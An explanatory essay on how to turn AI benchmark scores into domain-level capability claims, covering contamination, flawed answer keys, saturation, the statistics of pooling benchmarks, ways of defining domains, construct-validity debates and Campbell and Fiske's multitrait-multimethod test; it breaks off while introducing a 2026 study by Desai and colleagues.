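# Making and judging claims about AI capability by domain instead of by single benchmark

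## Benchmarks, capability domains and why results are pooled

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside evaluators use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do, and they often report the results as claims about whole fields, such as that a model is "good at mathematics" or "strong in cybersecurity". Any one test covers far less than such a claim, so researchers support it by pooling the results of several benchmarks from the same field.

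Most of the models under test are language models, systems that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build them. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, many from the internet. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. Pre-training matters for testing because a test posted on the internet can end up in the training text.

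Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. A GPQA Diamond item is a graduate-level science question with four answer choices. A FrontierMath item is a very hard mathematics problem, for which the model submits a short program that returns the answer. It gets one point if the answer is right and zero otherwise. A SWE-bench Verified item is a bug report from a real software project, and the model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. The score is usually the percentage of items that the model gets right.

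A capability domain is a stated class of tasks, such as mathematics or software engineering. A domain-level claim describes how a model performs across that class, including on tasks that nobody has tried it on. A typical example is Epoch AI's September 2026 headline in *AI in math* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pools benchmarks into an index of capability and also computes versions of the index for single domains. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but its 164 on the software engineering version was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

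### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose a model answers 82% of the items on a mathematics benchmark correctly. People base at least four claims on a result like that, each stronger than the last.

1. The model got 82% of these items right. This is its benchmark accuracy.
2. The model would get about 82% right on other items of the same kind. This is its generalised accuracy, the share it would get right across the wider population of similar items.
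3. The model is good at mathematics. This is a domain-level claim.
4. The model is highly capable across domains: at mathematics, programming, law and so on.

Benchmark accuracy is close to a plain record of what happened, though it depends on the answer key and on settings such as whether the model could run code. Inferring generalised accuracy from it requires assuming that the items are a fair sample of their kind and that the model had not seen them before. The domain-level claim requires further assumptions, because a benchmark can leave out parts of a domain. Mathematics, for example, includes writing proofs and finding flaws in other people's arguments, and a benchmark whose answers are all single numbers contains neither task. A claim across domains needs evidence from each domain, or a reason to think that one underlying ability (statisticians call it a general factor) drives performance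 in all of them.

People want the stronger claims. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children, and do not really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. Inferring that ability from a benchmark score depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability that people take it to measure.

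### Why one benchmark is weak evidence about a domain

A model may have been trained on the test items or their answers, which is called contamination. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a well-documented case. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each item over 15 turns, and looked for details that they could only have learned beforehand. All three reproduced the original human-written fix, or exact wording from the problem, for at least some items. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when the prompt gave only an item's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

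One way to check for contamination is to test a model on new items. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On a version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer items may be harder, so these figures don't show how much of the drop, if any, is due to memorisation. Either way, anyone who took the 100% score as a measure of general accuracy would have greatly overestimated Astra's performance on the newer items.

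Answer keys contain mistakes, and those for difficult benchmarks contain many. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used collection of expert-level questions. They verified 668 as released, repaired 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or answer had been wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a similar clean-up in June 2026 of a benchmark that expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The clean-up corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set.

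Wrong answer keys and contamination can also make each other worse. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, choosing ones that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found 59.4% of them flawed, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Many of the flawed tests reject correct solutions because they require a detail that the problem statement omits. In one case the hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 supplied it, and its written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. A better programmer who didn't know the parameter's name would have failed the problem.

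Scores can also be too close to the ceiling to separate models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest level yet observed and differ by no more than statistical noise. They compared the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation on 29. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA Diamond as "clearly saturated", and in OpenAI's launch figures for Astra, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Astra's score of 97.6% means it missed one of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private.

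Akhtar and colleagues note that when a benchmark is sound, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task. A saturated benchmark can therefore still help to show that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, but it can't show that one leading model is better at it than another.

Benchmark scores also reflect details of format and wording that have little to do with the ability being tested. Bean, Hafner and colleagues reviewed more than four hundred benchmarks and point out in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence* that many require answers in JSON, a strict layout for data, so a model that is bad at producing JSON can look incapable of the task itself. Bengio and colleagues report that irrelevant information in a mathematics problem can lower accuracy significantly, and Kearns cites studies in which changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores.

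### The case for pooling

Kearns writes that having only one mathematics benchmark would be a problem. But there are many, and with so many separate measurements, the estimate of mathematical capability should improve "simply by the law of large numbers".

Suppose a model's true level in some domain is 70, and four benchmarks would each give it that score if they had no faults. Leaked items raise its score on the first by 8 points, wrong answer keys lower it on the second by 6, an awkward answer format lowers it on the third by 4, and a lucky choice of topics raises it on the fourth by 3. The four scores are 78, 64, 66 and 73. Each is off by at least 3 points, but their average is 70.25. The errors mostly cancel because the faults are separate and happen to push the scores in different directions.

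That example is fortunate. In general, if the faults are independent, have a typical size of $\sigma$ points, and are as likely to raise a score as to lower it, the average of $k$ benchmarks has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging four benchmarks therefore halves the typical error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter.

The condition is independence, and it is a demanding one. Suppose that every benchmark in the pool also has a fault in common, of typical size $\tau$. Averaging does nothing to it, and the typical error of the average becomes

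$$\sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}.$$

With $\sigma = 6$ and $\tau = 4$, a single benchmark misses by about 7.2 points and an average of four by 5. An average of a hundred still misses by just over 4, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring the error below 4. Averaging also fails to remove errors that push scores in the same direction, even when their causes are unrelated. Leaks raise scores and hardly ever lower them, so if all four benchmarks have leaked, by different amounts and for unrelated reasons, their average is still too high. Wrong answer keys could offset some of this. *BenchMarker* (2026) finds that accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks tends to be higher on contaminated items and lower on badly written ones, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be the same size.

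Real benchmarks are less independent than their number suggests. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys by comparing the answers of 114 models to some 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones when an item is labelled correctly, but the pattern tends to reverse when it is mislabelled. Of the 200 items that looked most suspicious by this measure, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference labels that a strong language model had compiled from the judgements of several others. Some of the mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and in MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, had passed unchanged into later benchmarks built from them, sometimes into many generated variants of the same item. Averaging such a benchmark with those built from it counts the same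 wrong key several times.

A wrong answer key often does little harm to a comparison between two models, since both lose the same item. It can distort the comparison when one model has learned the wrong answer. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model trained to grade other models' output) that agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled items 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on overlapping data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark; the responses alone cannot show which. Pooling related benchmarks would count that model's false advantage repeatedly.

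Contamination is also likely to affect several benchmarks in a domain at once. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, and developers then struggle to keep them out of training data. If a model's training text includes one public mathematics benchmark, it probably includes others for the same reason.

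The hardest shared fault to notice is an omission. Epoch AI describes the classic recipe for a reasoning benchmark: text only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts in a few hours. If every benchmark in a pool follows this recipe, the pooled score contains no information about work that is long, messy or hard to grade. Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out a method for pooling, acknowledges that the result inherits most of the limitations of the benchmarks in it. In November 2026, Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. Its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its pooled index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but this is the result one would expect if the pooled benchmarks shared an omission.

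So the number of benchmarks in a pool matters less than how different they are. Adding a fifth benchmark reduces both terms under the square root if it has new authors, new items and a different answer format, but it reduces neither if it reuses items from the other four.

### Rank correlation

Before pooling benchmarks, it is useful to know whether they rank models in the same order. Rank correlation measures this. For example, five models, V to Z, might each take two tests.

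| Model | Score on test 1 | Rank | Score on test 2 | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 91 | 1 | 61 | 2 | 1 |
| W | 84 | 2 | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 70 | 3 | 40 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 66 | 4 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 52 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The two tests disagree only about which of V and W comes top. The usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation, turns the squared differences $d^2$ for $n$ models into one number:

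$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

The value is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and −1 when the orders are exactly opposite. A value near 0 means that a model's rank on one test doesn't help predict its rank on the other.

Rank correlation depends only on order, so test 2 being much harder than test 1 doesn't affect the 0.9. This is convenient for benchmarks of unequal difficulty, but quite different scores can still have a high rank correlation. For example, Akhtar and colleagues checked their measure of saturation by recomputing it from the top three models on each benchmark instead of the top five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, yet only 48.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands from "very low" to "very high".

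A high rank correlation also does not show why two tests agree. Both may measure mathematical ability, or one may contain items copied from the other, including errors in the answer key.

### Models A and B

Take two invented models and four invented mathematics benchmarks of 500 items each. The scores are percentages of items right.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
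| Model A | 82 | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| Model B | 76 | 71 | 59 | 54 |

Model A scored higher than Model B on all four benchmarks, but that result covers only these 2,000 items. "Model A is better at mathematics than Model B" is a domain-level claim, and nobody can test it against these eight scores until someone specifies which tasks "mathematics" covers.

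## Stating the claim and defining the domain

The claim "Model A is good at mathematics" is hard to contradict. If Model A fails at proofs, a defender can call proofs a special case, and if it fails without a calculator, they can say that hardly anyone works without one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts this among the open problems of AI measurement: people claim "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. Results can contradict a claim only if the person making it decides beforehand which failures would count against it.

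*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes test evidence by five fields: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Reynolds uses them to check whether one study's conclusion can serve as a premise for the next, but they can also be used to write down a single claim. For the two invented models, the fields might be filled in as follows, with "system" in place of "object".

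| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model A as released on 1 March and Model B as released on 15 February, each with a Python interpreter |
| Population of tasks | Problems in algebra, analysis, geometry, combinatorics and probability, from the last year of school to graduate level, each with one answer that a program can check |
| Conditions | No internet access, one attempt per problem, the same limit on the length of reasoning, each developer's recommended prompt |
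| Outcome | Model A gets a larger share of the problems right than Model B |
| Period | Runs carried out in April |

The claim can now be refuted. If someone writes a few hundred new problems of this kind, runs both models in April under these conditions, and Model B comes out ahead by more than chance would explain, the claim is false. Poor results on proofs would not refute it, because it does not cover proofs.

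Each field can change the answer. A model's name alone doesn't identify a system, because companies sell the same model with and without search, code execution and other additions. Reynolds points out that people can miss the difference between the system a developer tests and the one a customer uses, because both are called "the model".

Conditions matter for a similar reason. Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmark testing singles out internet access, because a model with a search tool may look the answers up. The prompt matters too, though less obviously. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government institutes for outside evaluators, notes that a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what a model could do. Giving both models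 the same prompt and giving each its own best prompt are both defensible, but they measure different things.

The outcome needs a more precise definition than "share right." Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes two systems with the same accuracy, one that fails on the same tasks in every run and one that fails on different tasks each time. Suppose both score 70% and an evaluator runs every task five times. The consistent system gets 70% of the tasks right in all five runs. If the other has an independent 70% chance on each attempt, it gets only $0.7^5$, or about 17%, right in all five. This difference may not matter to a user who will check every answer, but it should matter to someone who plans to leave the system unattended, for whom "right in every run" is the better outcome to specify.

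The period matters because companies update models without renaming them, and benchmark items leak into training data over time. A result from April is therefore weak evidence about a model with the same name in December.

### Rival claims that fit the same scores

Results alone can't show how far an ability extends. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic reason in the 1950s. He defined an emerald as "grue" if someone first examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

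Reynolds shows that benchmark scores raise the same difficulty as grue emeralds, but with ordinary descriptions. A model might do well on a set of legal questions that each come with the text of the relevant law. Its results would fit "can reason about law", "can answer legal questions when the text is supplied" and "can recognise patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions imply the same results on every item in the benchmark, but different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the law currently in force, compare several sources and write a memo with citations.

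Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help distinguish between the three descriptions. Ten thousand more with the text supplied would make the score more precise but would support all three equally, so fifty questions without the text would be more useful.

Goodman answered that some predicates, such as "green", have a long record of successful use in prediction, which he called entrenchment. "Good at mathematics" has such a record for people: a student who does well in one mathematics exam usually does well in the next, and can often explain the method too. Its record for language models is much shorter, so our trust in it comes mostly from experience with people. Reynolds draws the more modest lesson that evaluators should state the rule by which they extend a result, so that others can challenge it, and doesn't rely on entrenchment or any other single test.

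Extending a claim to untested cases requires evidence beyond an assertion that they are similar to the tested ones. An evaluator can sample the new cases directly, or vary a feature that might be responsible for the score, such as the supplied text. Evaluators can also repeat the test with new question templates or new families of models, or at a later date. Background knowledge can explain why some differences between the tested and untested cases should matter and others shouldn't.

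### Where to draw the boundary

The population of tasks is usually the hardest field to fill in, because it sets the domain's boundary. Evaluators have drawn boundaries by subject, by a theory of human abilities, by occupation and by type of risk. The same item can fall into a domain under every scheme. For example, calculating how much of a toxic compound a reaction will yield is chemistry by subject, quantitative reasoning by ability, process chemistry by occupation and, for some compounds, a weapons risk.

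Dividing domains by **subject** is the most common scheme and the easiest to use. Syllabuses already divide subjects into topics, so an evaluator can list what a set of benchmarks leaves out, and readers know roughly what "physics" covers. Using it means assuming that tasks on the same topic require the same skill. Computing a number and proving a theorem about it both belong to number theory, but a model could be much better at one than the other.

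Subject headings can also separate tests that have a lot in common. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how Artificial Analysis builds its index of model ability, groups the tests under knowledge work, coding, science and general. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is under coding and Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 is under science. Judging by their names, both have the model work at a command line, so a model that handles command lines well might look strong in both domains because of that one skill. The index has no heading for mathematics, though its list of legacy tests includes two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2025.

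**Human abilities.** Psychologists have spent decades studying which of people's test scores rise and fall together, and the Cattell–Horn–Carroll scheme (CHC) is the best supported summary of their findings. Freiesleben describes its three levels in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The middle level consists of broad abilities, including reasoning and working memory, each treated as a weighted combination of tasks. The top level is a general factor behind all the broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to AI in *A Definition of AGI*, dividing general intelligence into ten broad abilities.

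CHC gives an evaluator a ready-made list of abilities to cover, so a gap such as poor long-term memory is harder to overlook, and it predicts which scores should correlate. Using it assumes that a structure found in people also holds for language models. Freiesleben concedes that this assumption is far from trivial and that reasoning may occupy a different place among the abilities of models. He would still start from the human scheme, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the evaluator intended. This is a good reason to borrow the vocabulary but a weaker reason to borrow the correlations, which need to be tested on models. A different approach, ADeLe, rates each test item by the abilities it demands.

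**Occupation.** The knowledge-work group in the Artificial Analysis index comes close to defining a domain by occupation. The company also runs a version of GDPval, which OpenAI built from the work of people in dozens of occupations. Such domains are useful to employers, who can compare a model's output with an employee's. Using them means assuming that a job is roughly the sum of the tasks someone has written down and packaged with the necessary files, but much of a job may consist of finding out what the task is. Failures are also hard to diagnose, since a bad financial report could come from poor arithmetic, a misread spreadsheet or a misunderstanding of what the client wanted.

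A domain can be defined by risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on a recent example, DualChem. Scale AI published this benchmark in October 2026 with NIST's AI testing centre to help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry. A domain drawn this way leaves out most of chemistry and concentrates on what would matter to the decision. It depends on a threat model, which is an account of who might do what harm and which steps they would need help with. If the threat model is wrong, even an excellent benchmark can measure the wrong thing. Refusals also complicate the results, because a model that declines to answer gets a low score whether or not it knows the chemistry. The International Network therefore notes that evaluators who want to find the upper limit of a model's ability may have to revise their prompts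 to reduce refusals.

Anyone making a claim should state which scheme they use to define domains, especially since published indexes mix schemes. In the Artificial Analysis index, science is a subject, knowledge work is a range of occupations, and "general" seems to cover whatever the other groups don't. A lead in one group is therefore a different kind of result from a lead in another.

### What "reasoning" means when the reasoner is a model

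"Mathematics" can mean just a class of tasks, and then the five fields define it well enough. "Reasoning" is harder to define because people use the word for something in the reasoner that shows up across many kinds of task. Researchers disagree about what could give the word a definite meaning when applied to a language model.

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) begin with the claim that someone wants to make. Suppose a system accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Someone might claim that it can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The first claim is about a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, while the second is about a construct, an abstract quantity that they can measure only indirectly.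 Salaudeen and colleagues require more evidence as the gap between the measurement and the claim widens.

They follow Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing who treat validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of a score. On this view, nobody can call a benchmark valid or invalid until they know what someone wants to infer from it. Depending on the inference, an evaluator may need to check whether the items cover the relevant content, whether scores agree with an established measure, whether they separate abilities that should be distinct, whether they generalize to other settings, and what happens when people act on them. To test the textbook claim, an evaluator can skip most of these checks and give the system some textbook questions.

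That would be wise even for the step from olympiad problems to linear algebra. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this step reasonable because olympiad problems, they say, often involve undergraduate techniques. But the organisers choose problems that pupils can solve without linear algebra. The step may well hold for current models, but the content overlaps less than Salaudeen and colleagues suppose.

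Freiesleben objects that this approach mostly addresses what follows from a score and offers little help in working out what the score measures. A person who hears that a model "reasons well" expects it to do well at many tasks, from legal cases to planning. Listing the evidence for each inference doesn't explain why those tasks belong together. He adds that once validity includes the ethical and practical consequences of using a test, it becomes hard to tell where anyone has established it.

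His alternative comes from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, who in 1955 proposed that an abstract ability gets its meaning from its place in a *nomological network*. This is a web of stated relations between the ability, other abilities and observable results. Applied to reasoning in language models, it reverses the usual order of work:

1. Write down the network before building any benchmark. With CHC as the starting point, reasoning consists of inductive tasks such as continuing sequences, deductive tasks such as syllogisms, and planning tasks such as multi-step search. It should also correlate with working memory and the other broad abilities.
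2. Build and validate a test for each narrow task.
3. Check whether the scores are related in the way the network predicts.

A single benchmark with "reasoning" in its name would fail at the first step because it doesn't cover the parts of reasoning listed in the network.

Denny Borsboom, another theorist of psychological measurement, takes a stricter position. He holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this condition is too strict for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. In his assessment, researchers who study the internals of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition. Borsboom also objects to networks because few, if any, terms in psychology have enough known relations to determine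 a unique meaning. Freiesleben answers that psychologists know of too few relations because they can't put the same people through hundreds of tests, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy.

That answer is only partly convincing. Running more benchmarks produces more correlations, but somebody still has to decide which correlations the meaning of "reasoning" requires. Suppose a network predicts that reasoning scores will rise with working-memory scores, but among language models they don't. The failed prediction alone doesn't show whether the reasoning benchmark is bad, the memory benchmark is bad, or models differ from people.

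Salaudeen and colleagues can also point out that their framework already includes checks on convergence and discrimination, which are the sort of relations a network contains, and calls for them when the claim is about a construct. They also argue that a benchmark that falls short as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim. Evaluators have many existing scores and can't build a new test for every question, so discarding results until someone has finished a theory of reasoning would be wasteful.

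Reynolds makes a different objection to Freiesleben. Even if the network were complete and every prediction held, it would not show that the relation between test scores and performance still holds once a company turns the bare model into a product with document search, or that the people reviewing the product's output catch its mistakes. Those steps need their own evidence, which evaluators can collect even if no one ever settles what "reasoning" means.

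The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Kane distinguished observable attributes from theoretical constructs and accepted that inferences about constructs typically need a network. Freiesleben accepts that his account would gain from Messick's and Kane's approach when the question is how to use the scores. The choice therefore depends mainly on how the claim is worded. "Model A solves more problems of this kind than Model B" is about an observable attribute and requires a fair sample of problems. "Model A is the better mathematical reasoner" also requires some of the network. Anyone who can't supply the network can drop the word "reasoner" and still report nearly everything the scores support.

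### How often benchmarks come with a definition

An evaluator who pools existing benchmarks might hope that their creators have already done this work. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) checked how often they have. Expert reviewers used a shared codebook to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from the proceedings of leading AI conferences. The codebook covered the phenomenon each benchmark is meant to capture, the task used to measure it, the scoring, and the claims the creators make from the results.

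Roughly half of the benchmarks test something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half come with any justification that they measure what they should. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so many reported wins could be due to chance. And 38% reuse material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which makes it more likely that models have seen the items and that two benchmarks in a pool have the same faults.

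A contested definition is still a definition, so the first figure doesn't mean that half of the creators failed to say what they were measuring. The figure on justification is probably generous, since a paper can offer a weak justification. The review also covers only conference papers, and the many benchmarks that companies and testing institutes publish elsewhere could be better or worse.

The recommendations in *Measuring what Matters*, which start with defining the phenomenon and end with justifying construct validity, are mainly for people who build benchmarks. Someone who combines existing benchmarks has to write the missing definitions, and may find that two tests with the same label were meant to measure different things.

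Official guidance now covers part of this. NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments on it until 31 March in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It appears to have still been a draft in July, when the International Network published guidance that builds on AI 800-2 and links to the initial public draft. Both sets of guidance are voluntary.

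According to Smith's summary, NIST wants evaluators to state the capability they are measuring and how they intend to use the results. For each benchmark, they should record what it measures and whether that is the target capability or a proxy for it. They should also avoid drawing conclusions that go beyond the benchmark's purpose. The International Network adds that evaluators should list what their definition excludes and, where an ability has components, measure them separately. For example, a mathematics problem told as a long story tests reading as well as mathematics, so a low score could reflect difficulty with either.

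The International Network's guidance does not quite reach domain-level claims because it explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, the step that turns a set of scores into a claim about ability in a domain such as mathematics.

### Choosing the benchmarks before seeing the scores

After writing down the claim, the evaluator should choose benchmarks for it without knowing how the models score on them. Suppose two models are equally good, so that each has a 50% chance of winning any given benchmark, independent of the others. If the evaluator names four benchmarks in advance, a particular model has a one in 16 chance of winning all four. If the evaluator instead sees the results on eight benchmarks and then chooses four to report, the chance of being able to show that model winning all four rises to 163 in 256, or 64%, because it only needs to win at least four of the eight. Leaving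 ties aside, at least one of the two models always wins four or more of the eight, so an evaluator with no preference between them can always report four wins out of four for one of them.

Few people would do this on purpose, but an evaluator who drops a benchmark because its result "looks odd" is doing a milder version of it. A developer choosing which scores to include in a launch announcement also has an obvious interest in the outcome. Scores for well-known models are often already public, so evaluators can't be truly blind to them. In that case, written rules for inclusion are the next best option, because others can apply them and check whether they get the same list.

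The most important rule is to compare the topics in the claim with the candidate benchmarks and look for gaps in coverage. This includes reading some of the benchmark items, since a benchmark's name is a poor guide to its contents. For the comparison of Models A and B, a table of topics and benchmarks might look like this.

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
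| Level | Last year of school | Competition | Undergraduate | Graduate |
| Topics | Algebra, probability | Algebra, geometry, combinatorics | Algebra, analysis, probability | Algebra, analysis |
| Answer | Number | Number | Multiple choice | Program that returns the answer |

The tasks should span the range of difficulty in the claim and suit the models under test. A benchmark so hard that two models both score near zero can't distinguish them any better than a saturated one. Human scores help readers interpret model scores, since 10% could be dismal or remarkable.

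Answer formats should vary, so that a model's trouble with one format isn't mistaken for weak mathematical ability. Automatic grading limits how much they can vary. The International Network warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily, and it recommends checking automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. None of the four benchmarks above contains a proof, probably because other kinds of answer are easier to grade.

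Saturated benchmarks should normally stay out of a comparison. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) states that a leaderboard score's validity depends on the benchmark being unsaturated and uncontaminated. Including a saturated benchmark can also make the gap between models look smaller. If Model A leads Model B by 6, 3, 7 and 4 points on four benchmarks, its average lead is 5 points. Adding a fifth benchmark on which both score 97% reduces that average to 4, although the models haven't changed.

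The rule is different for a claim about a single model because saturation can reflect real mastery, as Akhtar and colleagues noted. If the claim is that Model A can reliably solve school-level problems, a saturated school-level benchmark with a sound answer key and no sign of leaks is the right evidence to use. The evaluator should decide which kind of claim they are judging before discarding any benchmark.

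In the table for Models A and B, algebra appears in all four benchmarks, but geometry and combinatorics appear only in Benchmark 2, so any fault in that benchmark affects all the evidence on those two topics. An evaluator could spot this before running either model, and could then look for another benchmark that covers them or take them out of the claim. The choice could change the result, because Model A's lead is smallest on Benchmark 2.

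## Testing whether benchmarks with the same label agree

All four benchmarks for Models A and B have "mathematics" in their description, and an evaluator can read the items to check that they cover the right topics. To check that the benchmarks measure the same ability, the evaluator needs scores from other models. With only A and B, the rank correlation between any two benchmarks is either 1 or −1, barring ties. With thirty models, the evaluator can see whether models that do well on Benchmark 1 also do well on Benchmark 2. The evaluator can also decide which benchmarks belong together without considering whether the decision favours A or B.

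A simple version of this check measures how well each benchmark agrees with the others in its domain. *Benchmark^2* (2026) does this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The paper counts an average above 0.7 as high consistency and one below 0.4 as low. But if a mathematics benchmark agrees just as well with a law benchmark, its agreement with other mathematics benchmarks is no evidence that they measure mathematics in particular.

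### Campbell and Fiske's test

Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated every test as a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. Both affect the scores, so to separate their effects, a researcher has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each. The methods should be as independent as possible.

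For language models, the traits could be ability in mathematics and in law, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and written answers. Suppose thirty models take all four tests, with these invented correlations:

| | Maths, multiple choice | Law, multiple choice | Maths, written | Law, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.95 | | | |
| Law, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
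| Maths, written | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | |
| Law, written | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The numbers on the diagonal are reliabilities, which measure how well a test agrees with a repeat of itself. Campbell and Fiske look for four things in the rest of the table.

1. Tests of the same ability in different formats should have a correlation well above zero. It is 0.80 for mathematics and 0.60 for law.
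2. These correlations should be higher than those between tests that differ in both ability and format, which are 0.50 and 0.45. Mathematics and law both pass.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different abilities tested in the same format, which are 0.70 for multiple choice and 0.65 for written answers. Mathematics passes, but law fails.
4. The abilities should be related in the same way in every format. Checking this takes at least three abilities. If programming were added and it correlated more with mathematics than with law in multiple choice, it should do so in written answers too.

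The first condition tests convergence, and the other three test discrimination. Law fails on discrimination because the multiple-choice law test ranks models more like the multiple-choice mathematics test than like the written law test. Sharing a format raises the correlation between mathematics and law from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Someone who had seen only the higher correlation might have attributed it to a reasoning ability common to both subjects.

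Real tests of people often failed in this way. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a test of "social intelligence", three parts correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, while the part on recognising mental states correlated at 0.47 with an ordinary vocabulary test.

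Noise complicates the comparison because an unreliable test correlates weakly with everything. If two tests have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, the correlation between their scores is roughly the true correlation multiplied by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$. A true correlation of 0.90 shrinks to about 0.60 when the reliabilities are 0.90 and 0.50. A modern extension of the method, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, compares estimated correlations between the underlying variables instead of between raw scores.

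Discrimination is also harder to establish than convergence. A minimal case for convergence needs only two clearly different methods that agree, but a test can be shown to differ only from the abilities included in the table. A mathematics benchmark shown to be distinct from law benchmarks may still be indistinguishable from programming benchmarks.

### Reasoning, knowledge and refusal

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety-related behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Because these benchmarks don't form a neat grid of abilities and formats, the researchers labelled each one using its creators' description or the categories of HELM, an earlier large study. They then compared correlations within and between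 labels.

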